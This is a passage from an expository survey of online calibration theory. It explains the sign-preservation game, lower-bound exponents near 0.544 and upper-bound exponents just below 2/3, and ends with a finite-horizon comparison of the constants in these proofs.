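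1. Give every bin below 1/2 the weight 1 and every bin above 1/2 the weight −1. Since the coin is fair, $y_t - p_t$ has mean $\tfrac12 - p_t$, and the weight makes this positive. The weighted sum therefore has mean D, so the expected error is at least D.
2. Give every bin the same weight, either 1 or −1, whichever makes the sum positive. The sum is then the absolute value of $\sum_t (y_t - \tfrac12) + \sum_t (\tfrac12 - p_t)$. The first part has a mean size of about $0.4\sqrt T$, and the second part can cancel at most D of it on average. The expected error is therefore at least $0.4\sqrt T - D$.

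Adding the two inequalities removes D:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl|\sum_t (y_t - \tfrac12)\Bigr| \;\approx\; 0.2\sqrt T.$$

A forecaster who stays close to 1/2 can't cancel the coin's noise, and one who moves far enough from 1/2 to cancel it adds error by moving. Over a thousand rounds, every forecaster has an expected calibration error of at least about 6.3, half the error from always forecasting 1/2. The first step of the argument uses a weight that jumps at 1/2. Smooth calibration error doesn't allow such jumps, and Ji and Gu note that fair coins force far less smooth calibration error.

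According to Zhang, this was the only general lower bound for many years.

### How a forecaster repairs old errors

Coins with other probabilities don't help the adversary if he fixes the probabilities in advance and the forecaster knows them. As Qiao and Valiant point out, she can state their average in every round, which leaves only noise of order $\sqrt T$. For example, if the probability rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.95 over a thousand rounds, she always states 0.5.

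An adversary who varies his probabilities in a way the forecaster can't foresee faces another difficulty, which Qiao and Valiant call "cover-up". Suppose 3,000 rounds consist of 1,000 fair coin tosses, then 1,000 ones, then 1,000 zeros. The forecaster states 1/2 during the tosses, and 480 ones occur, so the 1/2 bin has a residual of −20. When the ones begin, she knows that each outcome will be 1, but she keeps stating 1/2 for another 40 rounds, each of which raises the residual by 1/2, until it reaches zero. She then states 1 for the remaining ones and 0 for the zeros, and finishes with no error. If 520 ones had occurred during the tosses, she would have cancelled the residual in the same way during the first 40 zeros.

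A forecaster can sometimes reduce its expected error without knowing the next outcome. Suppose the 0.4 bin has a residual of −5 and the 0.6 bin has a residual of 5, and the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the outcome is 1, forecasting 0.4 lowers the error by 0.6 and forecasting 0.6 raises it by 0.4. If the outcome is 0, forecasting 0.4 raises the error by 0.4 and forecasting 0.6 lowers it by 0.6. The expected error falls by 0.1 in both cases.

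This works because the lower forecast has the negative residual. If the signs were reversed, the same coin toss would raise the expected error by 0.1 per round. An adversary who wants his gains to last should therefore leave positive residuals at low forecasts and negative residuals at high ones.

### Early stopping and sidestepping

Qiao and Valiant found two ways to limit these replies. The first, early stopping, lets the adversary preserve at least half of any calibration error reached during the game. Suppose the error reaches B after some round. Either the positive residuals or the negative ones account for at least B/2 of it. If the positive ones do, the adversary plays 1 in every remaining round. Outcome minus forecast is then never negative, so no residual can fall. If the negative ones do, the adversary plays 0 instead, and no residual can rise. The final error is at least B/2 in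 both cases.

An adversary who can change strategy partway through defeats a forecaster who puts every forecast in one bin. Against an adversary whose probabilities rise over the game, she states 0.5 each round and counts on the second half to offset the first. But after 500 of the 1,000 rounds, her residual is about −125. If the adversary then plays only zeros, she can avoid adding to it by stating 0, but she can't reduce it. She therefore has to keep her error small throughout the game.

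Sidestepping is meant to stop the forecaster from repairing old errors. The adversary picks each new probability so that stating the old value again pushes its residual further from zero on average. He starts with a fair coin. If the 1/2 bin then has a positive residual, he switches to a coin with probability 3/4, so stating 1/2 again raises the residual on average. If the residual is negative, he switches to 1/4. After a stretch with 3/4, he moves to 7/8 or 5/8 by the same rule.

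The adversary can usefully switch only about $\log_2 T$ times this way, because each switch halves the range of probabilities left to him. After that the range is narrower than $1/T$, and the forecaster can state one value for the rest of the game with almost no added error. If the game is divided into $k$ stretches of $T/k$ rounds, and each leaves a residual of order $\sqrt{T/k}$, the total is of order $\sqrt{kT}$. For a million rounds $k$ is about 20, so the total is at most about 4.5 times what a single coin forces. This factor grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$, so the exponent of $T$ stays at 1/2.

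To raise the exponent, the adversary needs many more stretches and must let the forecaster repair some of the residuals. Qiao and Valiant used a board game to model how many residuals the adversary can protect.

### The sign-preservation game

The board is a row of n cells, numbered from left to right and empty at the start. One player, the pointer, wants as many signs as possible on the board at the end. The other, the labeler, wants as few as possible. In each round:

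1. The pointer stops the game or points to an empty cell j.
2. The labeler deletes minus signs to the left of j and plus signs to the right of j.
3. The labeler writes a plus or a minus in cell j.

The game ends after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if the pointer stops it. In Qiao and Valiant's original game, the pointer may use each cell only once, and the labeler must delete every sign the rules allow. Dagan and colleagues introduced sign preservation with reuse, in which the pointer may return to a cell whose sign the labeler has deleted, and the labeler may choose which of the permitted deletions to make.

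Here is a game on four cells, with dots for empty cells.

| Round | Cell | Deletion | New sign | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none | + | · + · · |
| 2 | 3 | none | − | · + − · |
| 3 | 4 | the minus in cell 3 | − | · + · − |
| 4 | 3 | none | + | · + + − |

Three signs survive. The fourth move requires reuse, because the pointer has already used cell 3. In the original game he would have only cell 1 left, and pointing there would delete the plus in cell 2, so he could not get more than two signs.

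The labeler made a mistake in round 3. If she had written a plus in cell 4, the pointer's return to cell 3 would have deleted it. A labeler who makes every permitted deletion and always writes −, +, −, + in cells 1 to 4 never ends with more than two signs. This is because every plus lies to the left of every minus after each round, and any three cells of the pattern − + − + include a minus to the left of a plus. The pointer can always get two signs by starting in cell 2 and then moving to cell 3 if the labeler writes a plus, or to cell 1 if she writes a minus. If both sides play their best, the four-cell game therefore ends with two signs, with or without reuse.

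### What the signs stand for

In both papers' adaptive constructions, the n cells divide the range of probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3 into equal parts. With four cells, the midpoints are 0.375, 0.458, 0.542 and 0.625. When the pointer chooses a cell, the adversary spends a stretch of rounds tossing a coin whose probability of heads is that cell's midpoint.

At the end of the stretch, the adversary writes a plus in the cell if the forecaster's positive residuals in the cell's range outweigh the negative ones, and a minus otherwise. The forecaster thus unknowingly plays the labeler, while the adversary follows a good strategy for the pointer.

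Deleting a sign represents repairing a residual. A positive residual at 0.542 means that too many ones occurred when the forecaster stated 0.542. The forecaster can reduce it by stating 0.542 again while the adversary uses a coin with a lower probability. Pointing to a cell further left represents using such a coin, so it deletes a plus. In the four-cell game, the move to cell 4 in round 3 switches to a coin with probability 0.625, and the forecaster can use the extra ones to repair the negative residual at 0.542.

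If a plus survives, all later coins have probabilities at least 1/(6n) above every forecast in its cell. Each time the forecaster returns to one of those forecasts, that forecast's residual rises by at least 1/(6n) on average. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, she is then very unlikely to undo even half of the positive total through luck. The proof counts no error for a deleted sign, even if she doesn't make every repair the rules allow.

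The forecaster can also spread her forecasts over many values inside a cell, so the proof has to show that a residual of some size appears however she spreads them. Qiao and Valiant divide a stretch into $162\ln T$ blocks. In each block, the residuals in the cell reach the required total with probability at least 1/81, whatever happened before, so the probability that every block fails is at most $1/T^2$. Using so many blocks lowers the required total slightly, which puts a logarithmic factor into the bound.

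### From surviving signs to an exponent of 0.528

On 255 cells, the pointer can make every sign survive for eight rounds by bisection. He starts in the middle cell, continues in the middle of the right half after a plus or the left half after a minus, and repeats this in the half that remains. But eight signs are few for 255 cells, and bisection by itself has no cells left to choose after the eighth round.

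Qiao and Valiant solve this by nesting one board inside another, with 255 blocks of 255 cells each. The pointer plays eight rounds of bisection inside a block and then treats the block as a single cell, whose sign is the majority of its eight signs. Bisection on the outer board protects all eight block signs. In each of the first seven blocks, at least four signs agree with the majority and survive, and in the last block all eight do. This preserves at least 7 × 4 + 8 = 36 of the 64 signs.

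Every further level of nesting multiplies the number of cells by 255, the number of rounds by 8 and the guaranteed number of survivors by 4.5. On n cells the pointer thus plays about $n^a$ rounds and keeps at least order $n^b$ signs, with

$$a = \frac{\log 8}{\log 255} \approx 0.375, \qquad b = \frac{\log 4.5}{\log 255} \approx 0.271.$$

To turn this into calibration error, the adversary plays $n^a$ stretches of $T/n^a$ rounds. The forecaster has two options in a stretch.

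- **She mostly states values inside the current cell.** The coin's noise leaves a residual of order $\sqrt{T/n^a}$, ignoring logarithms. If she does this in every stretch, the $n^b$ surviving signs are worth $n^b\sqrt{T/n^a}$ together.
- **She mostly states values outside the cell.** Each such forecast is at least 1/(6n) away from the true probability. Over one stretch, this forces an error of order $T/n^{a+1}$ at the beginning or the end of it, and early stopping makes half of that error permanent.

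The adversary is sure only of the smaller amount. The two are equal when n is $T^{1/(a+2b+2)}$, and the error is then of order

$$T^{\frac{2b+1}{a+2b+2}},$$

up to logarithms. The nested boards give an exponent slightly above 0.528. This was the first lower bound with an exponent above 1/2. The formula exceeds 1/2 exactly when b is greater than a/2, which means that the surviving signs must outnumber the square root of the number of rounds. Bisection without nesting fails this condition once the number of rounds is a power of n.

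### A stronger link between the game and the error

Even a perfect pointer, who could keep a fixed fraction of n signs in n rounds, would get an exponent of only 3/5 from this formula, because a and b would both be 1. The weakness is in the second option above, where the argument ends the game after a single stretch of forecasts outside the cell. The error from that stretch therefore has to be as large as the whole bound. The adversary can achieve this only by using few cells, so that each forecast outside the current one adds a lot of error.

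Dagan and colleagues let such forecasts receive a sign in the same way as other forecasts. In their version, a stretch ends when either of two totals is large enough. The first is the sum of the absolute residuals inside the current cell. The second consists of positive residuals at forecasts below the cell and negative residuals at forecasts above it, which are the residuals that the current coin pushes away from zero.

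Their theorem assumes that for every n the pointer can make at least order $n^b$ signs survive in $n^a$ rounds on n cells, with reuse allowed. An adaptive adversary can then force an expected calibration error of order

$$T^{\frac{b+1}{a+2}},$$

up to logarithms. The exponent comes from choosing n to be about $T^{1/(a+2)}$. Each stretch then has about $T/n^a = n^2$ rounds. If the forecaster stays inside the cell, the noise over n² rounds is of order n. If she states values about 1/n away from the truth, the bias over n² rounds is also of order n. Every stretch thus produces a sign worth about n, and $n^b$ surviving signs are worth $n^{b+1}$.

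The forecaster might instead spend a stretch repairing old residuals, which delays the next sign. But the error available for repair is limited because each stretch adds only a bounded amount. The proof shows that with high probability the adversary completes all his stretches before round T. He then plays a constant outcome until the end, as in early stopping, and keeps at least half of the error.

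With a = b = 1, the exponent is 2/3. A million rounds would give 100 cells and 100 stretches of 10,000 rounds, and each stretch would leave a residual of order 100. If a fixed fraction of these residuals remained, the total would be of order 10,000, which is $T^{2/3}$. That would have matched the classical upper bound and settled the problem. Qiao and Valiant's formula gives about 16 cells and an error of order 4,000 for the same perfect pointer.

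No such pointer exists, because labelers have strategies that keep fewer signs. Dai and Fishelson found one that keeps so few that this theorem can't yield an exponent above about 0.659. However, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that an adversary can force an error of order $T^{2/3}$ in the harder task of staying calibrated within each of three separate groups.

The new theorem also improves the result of the older pointer strategy, raising $(b+1)/(a+2)$ from 0.528 to about 0.535 with the nested boards. Dagan and colleagues reach 0.54389 with a different strategy for the pointer, who decides all his moves before the game.

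### A pointer who ignores the signs

With four cells, this pointer starts in cell 2 or cell 3, then tosses a fair coin to choose between cell 1 and cell 4. A plus written in the first round survives if the coin picks cell 4, and a minus survives if it picks cell 1. Either sign survives with probability 1/2, so the pointer doesn't need to know which one the labeler wrote.

The general strategy labels each round with a different string of d digits, of which k are 0 and the rest are 1, using all such strings in increasing order. To find the cell for a round, the pointer replaces each 1 in the string with +1 or −1 according to a coin toss. Strings that agree on all digits before a given position share the toss for that position. The cells are the strings of +1, 0 and −1 with exactly k zeros, also in increasing order.

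At the first digit where a round's string differs from that of any later round, the earlier string has a 0 and the later one a 1. If the toss for that position gives +1, the later cell lies to the right of the earlier one, and if it gives −1, to the left. The earlier string has k zeros, so only k tosses determine on which side the later cells lie. With probability $2^{-k}$ all of them give +1, every later cell lies to the right, and a plus survives. A minus survives with at least the same probability. None of these k tosses has affected any cell so far, so the labeler can't learn anything about them from earlier moves.

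The strategy lasts $s = \binom{d}{k}$ rounds, uses a board of $n = s\,2^{d-k}$ cells, and never returns to a cell. More zeros give more rounds, at least while k is below d/2, but make each sign less likely to survive. If λ is the fraction of zeros, s grows like $2^{h(\lambda)d}$, where $h(\lambda) = -\lambda\log_2\lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda)$ is the binary entropy. The resulting exponent for the calibration error is

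$$\frac{2h(\lambda) + 1 - 2\lambda}{3h(\lambda) + 2 - 2\lambda}.$$

| Fraction of zeros λ | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.534 |
| 0.15229 | 0.5439 |
| 0.3 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best fraction is about 15 percent. At that fraction, the pointer plays roughly $n^{0.42}$ rounds on $n$ cells, and at least about $n^{0.32}$ signs survive on average. Substituting $a \approx 0.42$ and $b \approx 0.32$ into $(b+1)/(a+2)$ gives the same exponent.

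### Why an oblivious adversary is enough

Qiao and Valiant's adversary picks the next cell according to the signs of the residuals and stops early when the error is large. They conjectured that random choices could replace both of these reactions to the forecasts, and the strategy above makes this possible.

Dagan and colleagues' adversary draws the whole sequence of cells before round 1 and divides the horizon into s batches of nearly equal length. In each batch he tosses a coin whose probability depends only on the cell and lies between 1/4 and 3/4. He never looks at the forecasts or stops early.

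The proof gives a lower bound on how much each round adds to the expected final error. Let ε be the survival probability $2^{-k}$, and suppose T is about n²s, so that a batch has about n² rounds. The forecaster states p while the coin has probability q.

- If p is further from q than about 1/n, the residual of that bin moves by at least about 1/n on average. With probability at least ε, all later coins stay on the same side of p as q, so they can't on average push the residual back.
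- If p is closer to q than that, the coin's noise does the work. Since the adversary never returns to a cell, p is this close to the current probability in at most one batch. Over n² rounds the noise reaches about n, which is again 1/n per round.

Each round therefore contributes at least order ε/n, so the total is at least of order εT/n. Choosing k and d to suit the horizon gives a lower bound of order $T^{0.54389}$, which also applies to adaptive adversaries.

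The bound improves on coin flips only asymptotically. The proof guarantees an error of about 0.007 times εT/n, and the choice of the distance that counts as close loses another factor of 8. With these constants, the bound exceeds the coin-flip bound of $0.2\sqrt T$ only after about $10^{45}$ rounds, so fair coins give the larger proved error for any number of rounds a real forecaster will reach.

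### Why adaptive lower bounds don't transfer automatically

In many online problems, an adversary who reacts to the player's moves doesn't need to see them. He can simulate the game against her average move instead, as the oblivious adversary of Ji and Gu does. This works if the loss is convex in the moves, which means that the loss from playing the average of two moves is never more than the average of their two losses. A player who randomizes then does no better than if she played her average move.

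Calibration error isn't convex. Suppose the outcomes of two rounds are 1 and then 0. A forecaster has no error if she states 1/2 twice or if she states 1 and then 0, so she also has none if she tosses a coin before the game to choose between these plans. But her average forecasts over the coin toss are 3/4 and 1/4, which fall in different bins and have a total error of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The average forecasts form a deterministic method, and the threshold adversary forces an error of at least T/2 on any such method. If the usual conversion applied, T/2 would also be a lower bound for randomizing forecasters, which would contradict Hart's theorem. Ji and Gu give the same reason why the standard reduction fails for calibration error in general, although it works for their smooth version of it.

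A lower bound on calibration error for oblivious adversaries therefore needs its own proof, and Dagan and colleagues gave the first one with an exponent above 1/2. Qiao and Valiant had also asked whether an adversary can force more error by reacting to the forecasts. The known bounds don't answer this, since the best proved lower-bound exponent is 0.54389 for both kinds of adversary.

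## Forecasters that beat the two-thirds exponent

Hart's forecaster rounds the conditional mean $e_t$ to one of $N$ midpoints. Its rounding error is of order $T/N$ and its noise is of order $\sqrt{NT}$, so choosing $N$ of order $T^{1/3}$ balances the two at order $T^{2/3}$. Dagan and colleagues achieved a smaller exponent by making rounding errors from different times cancel. As in Hart's proof, they first assume that the forecaster knows $e_t$.

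### Choosing the direction of a rounding error

Suppose the forecaster may state 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and $e_t$ is 0.42 for a hundred rounds. The bias of p is the sum of $e_t - p$ over the rounds on which she states p. If she states the nearest value, 0.45, in every round, its bias is −3, whereas if she states 0.35 in every round, its bias is 7.

A smaller bias can be worse than a larger one. The forecaster can reduce the −3 at 0.45 only by stating 0.45 again when $e_t$ is above 0.45, and the 7 at 0.35 only by stating 0.35 again when $e_t$ is below 0.35. If the adversary keeps to low probabilities from then on, she can eliminate the 7 but not the −3.

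This is the labeler's problem in the sign-preservation game, where a plus stands for positive bias and a minus for negative bias. The forecaster plays the labeler implicitly in the lower-bound proofs, but Dagan and colleagues have her simulate the game explicitly. She treats each new $e_t$ as the pointer's choice of a cell and uses a good labeling strategy to choose the direction of her error.

### Removing old bias and placing new bias

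If the cells are intervals of width 1/8, then $e_t = 0.55$ lies in the cell from 0.5 to 0.625. When that cell holds a plus, the forecaster states 0.375, one cell width below the cell, and the round adds $0.55 - 0.375 = 0.175$ to the cell's bias. When it holds a minus, she states 0.75, one cell width above.

Before each forecast she goes through two steps.

1. **Bias removal.** She looks for a cell whose bias is larger than 1 in size and which the current $e_t$ can reduce. This means a positive bias to the right of the cell containing $e_t$, or a negative bias to its left. If she finds one, she repeats the forecast that created it. Suppose the cell from 0.5 to 0.625 has a bias of 1.4, built up by stating 0.375, and $e_t$ is now 0.3. Stating 0.375 again lowers the bias by 0.075.
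2. **Bias placement.** If there is nothing to remove, she turns to the cell that contains $e_t$. If it is empty, she makes the deletions that the rules allow and asks the labeling strategy for a sign. She then states the forecast that goes with the sign, which adds a little bias in the chosen direction.

Neighbouring intervals have to belong to different games. If $e_t$ were 0.45, which lies in the interval just left of the example's cell, stating 0.375 would increase the positive bias instead of reducing it. The forecaster therefore puts the even-numbered intervals in one game and the odd-numbered ones in another. Any other cell to the left in the same game then ends at or below 0.375.

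Because removal comes first, a placement deletes only signs with a bias of at most 1. Nearly all the bias at the end of the game therefore belongs to the surviving signs.

### Several thresholds and several scales

The remaining difficulty is that the adversary may return to a cell that already holds a sign before the forecaster has had a chance to remove the cell's bias. The pointer isn't allowed to do this. By returning repeatedly, the adversary could make the cell's bias grow without limit while the number of signs stayed the same.

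Dagan and colleagues give the forecaster a series of games on the same intervals, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $2^h$ on the bias of a cell. Once a cell's bias reaches the limit in one game, she continues in the game with twice the limit. Once it has reached the limit in every game, she moves to intervals half as wide, where a round adds at most half as much bias.

In a game with n cells, one round adds at most 1/n to a cell's bias, so reaching a limit of B takes at least nB rounds.

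- A game with limit B has at most about $4T/(nB)$ moves that count. To place a sign in the same cell again, the forecaster must first rebuild the cell's bias in the game with the next lower limit.
- She uses narrow intervals only where the wider ones have filled up, so she states few different probabilities. Their number K is of order $\sqrt{T/2^h}$, and the noise is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

The first count must allow for the possibility that the pointer wastes moves. If he points to a cell, receives a plus, and then points to its left, the plus disappears at once. The labeler deletes such a move from the record and returns to the state she was in before it. In the shortened record, every sign survives the next move, so the pointer must visit both sides of a cell before he can use it again. Those visits give the forecaster a chance to remove the bias stored in the cell.

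At the end, the bias in a game is at most the game's limit times the number of surviving signs, plus 2 for every cell used. Raising the highest limit $2^h$ reduces the number of distinct forecasts, and so the noise, but lets each surviving sign contribute more bias. With $T = 2^{18}$ and a highest limit of $2^6$, K is of order 64, the cube root of T.

A labeler who saves nothing, and leaves as many signs as there are cells or rounds, already gives an error of order $T^{2/3}$. Any real saving in signs therefore lowers the exponent. Suppose the labeler can always hold the number of survivors to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ when the game has n cells and n rounds. Then some forecaster has an expected calibration error of order

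$$T^{\,2/3 - \varepsilon/18}.$$

The proof actually gives $T^{(4-\varepsilon)/(6-\varepsilon)}$ times a logarithm, which is slightly smaller for large T. Beating 2/3 this way still required finding a labeler with positive ε.

### Why two independent halves are not enough

The labeler aims to leave at most order $n^\alpha t^\beta$ signs of each type after $t$ rounds on $n$ cells. She can easily achieve exponents that sum to 1, because there can't be more signs than cells or rounds, but she needs exponents that sum to $1 - \varepsilon$.

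An obvious approach is to split the board in half, run a separate copy of the strategy on each half, and prove the bound by induction on the size of the board. If each half receives t/2 of the rounds, the two bounds add up to

$$2\left(\frac n2\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac t2\right)^{\beta} = 2^{\,1-\alpha-\beta}\, n^\alpha t^\beta = 2^{\varepsilon}\, n^\alpha t^\beta.$$

The induction works only if the factor is at most 1, and for ε = 0.034 it is 1.024. A board with a million cells takes about twenty halvings, so the 2.4 percent excess compounds to 60 percent, which cancels the entire saving of $n^{\varepsilon}$.

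The calculation ignores that a move in one half can delete signs in the other. A move in the right half deletes every minus in the left half, and a move in the left half deletes every plus in the right half. The labeler needs these deletions to save her some fixed percentage at every split, and whether they do depends on how the pointer divides his moves.

If he gives at least two thirds of the rounds to one of the halves, she needs no deletions, because the uneven split already helps her. For β = 1/2, an even split gives $\sqrt{1/2} + \sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.414$, while a split of one third to two thirds gives $\sqrt{1/3} + \sqrt{2/3} \approx 1.394$.

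If he divides his moves roughly evenly between the two halves and goes back and forth, he deletes many signs of both types, because each return to the left half removes pluses on the right and each return to the right half removes minuses on the left.

The troublesome pointer fills the left half first and then stays in the right half. His first move on the right deletes the minuses on the left, but he never goes back to the left half, which would delete the pluses on the right.

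### Tilting toward one sign

The labeler responds by favouring minuses in the right half. Suppose the bounds for each half allow 50 surviving signs of each type. After the pointer crosses over, the left half has 50 pluses and no minuses. An untilted strategy on the right would add 50 of each, for totals of 100 pluses and 50 minuses. Tilting by a factor of 1.5 leaves at most 33 pluses and 75 minuses on the right, for totals of at most 83 pluses and 75 minuses.

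The combined total has risen from 150 to 158, but the induction bounds each type of sign separately, and the larger of the two counts has dropped from 100 to 83. The labeler can allow the extra minuses on the right because the pointer has just deleted the ones on the left.

To make this recursive, Dagan and colleagues give every copy of the strategy a whole number b that sets its tilt. For the copy on n cells, the bound on one type of sign is multiplied by $\lambda^{b}$ and the bound on the other is divided by $\lambda^{b}$, with λ = 1.5. Each copy passes its tilt to the copies for its two halves, down to single cells, where the strategy writes the sign that the tilt favours.

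Because the labeler can't know whether the pointer has moved out of the left half for good, she waits until the right half has received about half as many rounds as the left before starting a tilted copy there. If the pointer returns to the left half, or the right half's round count overtakes the left's, she restarts the procedure with a longer waiting time. Each completed attempt lasts at least twice as long as the one before, so the bound holds despite the signs left over from earlier attempts.

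This proves that some positive ε exists, which gives the first exponent below 2/3. The paper doesn't give a numerical value for ε. It sets $\varepsilon = 0.009(1-\beta)$, where β must be close enough to 1 to satisfy several inequalities. With λ = 1.5, one of these requires 1 − β to be below about 0.0115, so ε is at most about 0.0001, and the exponent of the calibration error falls by less than 0.00001.

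### A forecaster that runs in polynomial time

The forecaster above still needs to know $e_t$. The minimax theorem removes this need but does not provide an algorithm. In July 2026, Zhang replaced the minimax step with a computation that the forecaster can carry out in each round.

Zhang's forecaster makes up a substitute $\tilde e_t$ for the conditional mean and feeds it to the procedure of Dagan and colleagues, which returns the forecast $p_t$. Each term of a residual splits in a familiar way:

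$$y_t - p_t = (\tilde e_t - p_t) + (y_t - \tilde e_t).$$

The first part stays small for every sequence of substitutes, because the labeler's guarantee holds against every pointer. The substitutes only have to keep the sum of the second part small over the rounds with the same forecast, so they don't have to be good estimates of anything.

The forecaster chooses among about $\sqrt T$ candidates, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With a million rounds, they are 0.001 apart. For each candidate x, she runs one step on a copy of the procedure to see which forecast it would produce. For every forecast p she has used, she also keeps a total $R_p$, the sum of $y_t - \tilde e_t$ over the rounds on which she stated p. She then draws a candidate at random, with probabilities that make the totals grow slowly whichever outcome follows.

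For example, suppose the candidate 0.400 leads to a forecast with a total of 6, and 0.401 leads to one with a total of −3. She draws the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The part of the expected change in the squared totals that depends on their size is twice

$$\tfrac13\cdot 6\,(y - 0.400) \;-\; \tfrac23\cdot 3\,(y - 0.401) = 0.002,$$

and the outcome y has dropped out. This is how Foster's algorithm balances two neighbouring bins, except that the substitutes now take the place of the shared edge. In general, she finds the probabilities by solving a small zero-sum game in each round, as Fudenberg and Levine's forecaster does.

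The expected sum of the squared totals is at most about 5.8T. If there are K distinct forecasts, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the absolute totals by order $\sqrt{KT}$, the same as the noise when she knew $e_t$. The error is therefore of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}\log T$, with ε as before.

The running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. Leaving out the constant factor, that is about $3\times10^{11}$ steps for a thousand rounds, or five minutes on a computer that does a billion steps per second. For a million rounds it is about $2\times10^{22}$ steps, or about 600,000 years. Most of the steps are spent copying the complete record of past states for every candidate in every round. Zhang wanted only to show that the time is polynomial and did not try to store the states efficiently, so a faster version may well be possible.

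### The first explicit exponent

In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below two-thirds. They changed both the labeling strategy and how the forecaster uses it.

The labeler works in epochs of two phases. In the first phase, she runs separate copies on the two halves. This phase continues while the halves have very uneven numbers of requests or the current epoch is short compared with all earlier epochs combined, since either condition already provides the saving she needs. The second phase begins once the half with fewer requests has at least 1.64 percent as many as the other half and at least 1/9.49 as many as all earlier epochs combined.

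Suppose the pointer makes his first 1,000 moves in the left half of the board and then switches to the right half. His seventeenth move there starts the second phase. The labeler sets both copies aside and runs a new copy on the whole board, tilted toward minuses, for the next 414 moves. She then begins a new epoch. The game has now had 1,431 moves, so that epoch's second phase can't start until each half has received at least 151 new moves.

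The older strategy had four phases and tilted only one half. With two phases, the conditions for the proof are simple enough for a computer to search for good parameters. Dai and Fishelson found values for which the number of surviving signs is of order

$$n^{0.0082540892}\; t^{\,0.9574603467},$$

and checked the inequalities with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. The two exponents sum to $1 - \varepsilon$ with ε = 0.0342855641. The size of the board hardly matters, since the first factor is only about 1.12 for a million cells.

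They also made better use of the labeler. Their forecaster has a full series of limits only for the widest intervals and a single limit for each narrower width. At a horizon of $2^{20}$, this takes 30 simulated games, compared with about 180 in the older construction. The new forecaster also states the ends of the cell that contains $e_t$, whereas the older one went one interval's width beyond them.

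The resulting exponent follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of cells in each game at the widest scale. The highest limit there is $T/N^2$, and the game with that limit has about N moves that count, so about $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs survive. Together they carry a bias of order

$$\frac{T}{N^2}\cdot N^{1-\varepsilon} = \frac{T}{N^{1+\varepsilon}}.$$

The other games add only a constant factor, because their contributions shrink geometrically. There are order $N$ distinct forecasts, so the noise is of order $\sqrt{NT}$, as it was for Hart's forecaster. The improvement comes entirely from replacing $T/N$ with $T/N^{1+\varepsilon}$.

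The two parts are equal when N is $T^{1/(3+2\varepsilon)}$, and the error is then of order

$$T^{\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}}.$$

Putting in ε = 0.0342855641 gives

$$\frac{2.0342855641}{3.0685711282} = 0.66294228783\ldots,$$

which Dai and Fishelson round up to 0.662942288. With the same labeler, the formula $2/3 - \varepsilon/18$ would have given about 0.66476. The better reduction thus roughly doubles the gain over 2/3, from 0.0019 to 0.0037.

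Further tuning won't help much, since the best parameters in the numerical search lower the exponent by only another 0.000000006. A better labeler could lower it more, but both formulas stay above 3/5 even as ε approaches 1, when almost no signs survive. To come close to the lower bound of 0.54389, a forecaster would have to use the game differently or avoid using it.

Dai and Fishelson's forecaster isn't efficient because they rely on the minimax theorem. Zhang points out that any better bound for the sign game also improves the bound for the efficient forecaster. The correction layer needs a procedure that has small bias for every input and uses few distinct forecasts. The new construction appears to have both properties, which suggests that an efficient forecaster could achieve the exponent 0.662942288, but neither paper proves this.

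No lower exponent appears to have been published by early December 2026. In November, Ji and Gu still listed $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ and $T^{0.54389}$ as the upper and lower bounds. The new exponent closes about 3 percent of the gap between 0.54389 and 2/3.

### What the new exponent means at a finite horizon

At a million rounds, $T^{0.662942288}$ is only 5 percent smaller than $T^{2/3}$. Whether the forecaster gains anything depends on the constant factor, which is very large in Dai and Fishelson's proof.

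It comes from the labeler's induction. The proof doesn't analyse runs of up to $F = 10^{10}$ requests. For those it makes the constant C so large that the bound exceeds the number of requests and holds automatically, which takes

$$C = \frac{F^2}{0.8812} \approx 1.1\times10^{20}.$$

F has to be large because the inequalities contain rounding terms that shrink as F grows. When $F = 10^{10}$, the main rounding term is about $3\times10^{-10}$. With a smaller F, the parameters might have to be further from the best ones.

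From there the constant passes into the calibration error:

1. Adding the two types of sign, and allowing for boards whose size isn't a power of two, gives a bound of about $2.3\times10^{20}\,n^\alpha t^\beta$ on the surviving signs.
2. The forecaster multiplies the signs in each game by its limit and adds up the games. The geometric sums contribute a factor of about 68. Most of it comes from the limits at the widest scale, where each contribution is only 3 percent smaller than the next.
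3. There is an even and an odd game for every limit, which doubles the result.

The bias is then at most about $3\times10^{22}$ times $T^{0.662942288}$. At a million rounds, this bound is far above the largest possible error, a million. It falls below $T$ only after about $10^{67}$ rounds.

Foster's algorithm guarantees an expected error of at most $\tfrac32T^{2/3}$. A bound of the form $c\,T^{0.662942288}$ is smaller once $T^{0.003724}$ exceeds $c/1.5$, but this power of $T$ grows extremely slowly.

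| Constant c in the new bound | Rounds needed to improve on $\tfrac32T^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | about $10^{34}$ |
| 3 | about $10^{81}$ |
| 10 | about $10^{221}$ |
| $3\times10^{22}$ | about $10^{6000}$ |

The last row uses the number of cells chosen in the proof. With a constant this large, the forecaster would do better with more cells, which add noise but reduce bias. Rebalancing the two lowers c to a few times $10^7$ and moves the crossing point to around $10^{2000}$ rounds.

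A more careful proof could certainly reduce the constant, but the first rows of the table show that this alone would achieve little. Even with a constant of 2, the crossing point would be far beyond the length of any record of forecasts. The original proof by Dagan and colleagues has a much smaller constant in its bound on the signs, about 20, but its ε is also far smaller. It improves the exponent by less than 0.00001, so with a final constant of 3, the crossing point would come after more than $10^{50{,}000}$ rounds.

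These figures compare guarantees, and a forecaster's actual error can be much smaller than guaranteed. None of the three papers tests its forecaster on data. Foster's algorithm remains the better choice for a forecaster who wants a proved bound at a horizon she can reach.

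## How the best rate changes when the error is defined differently

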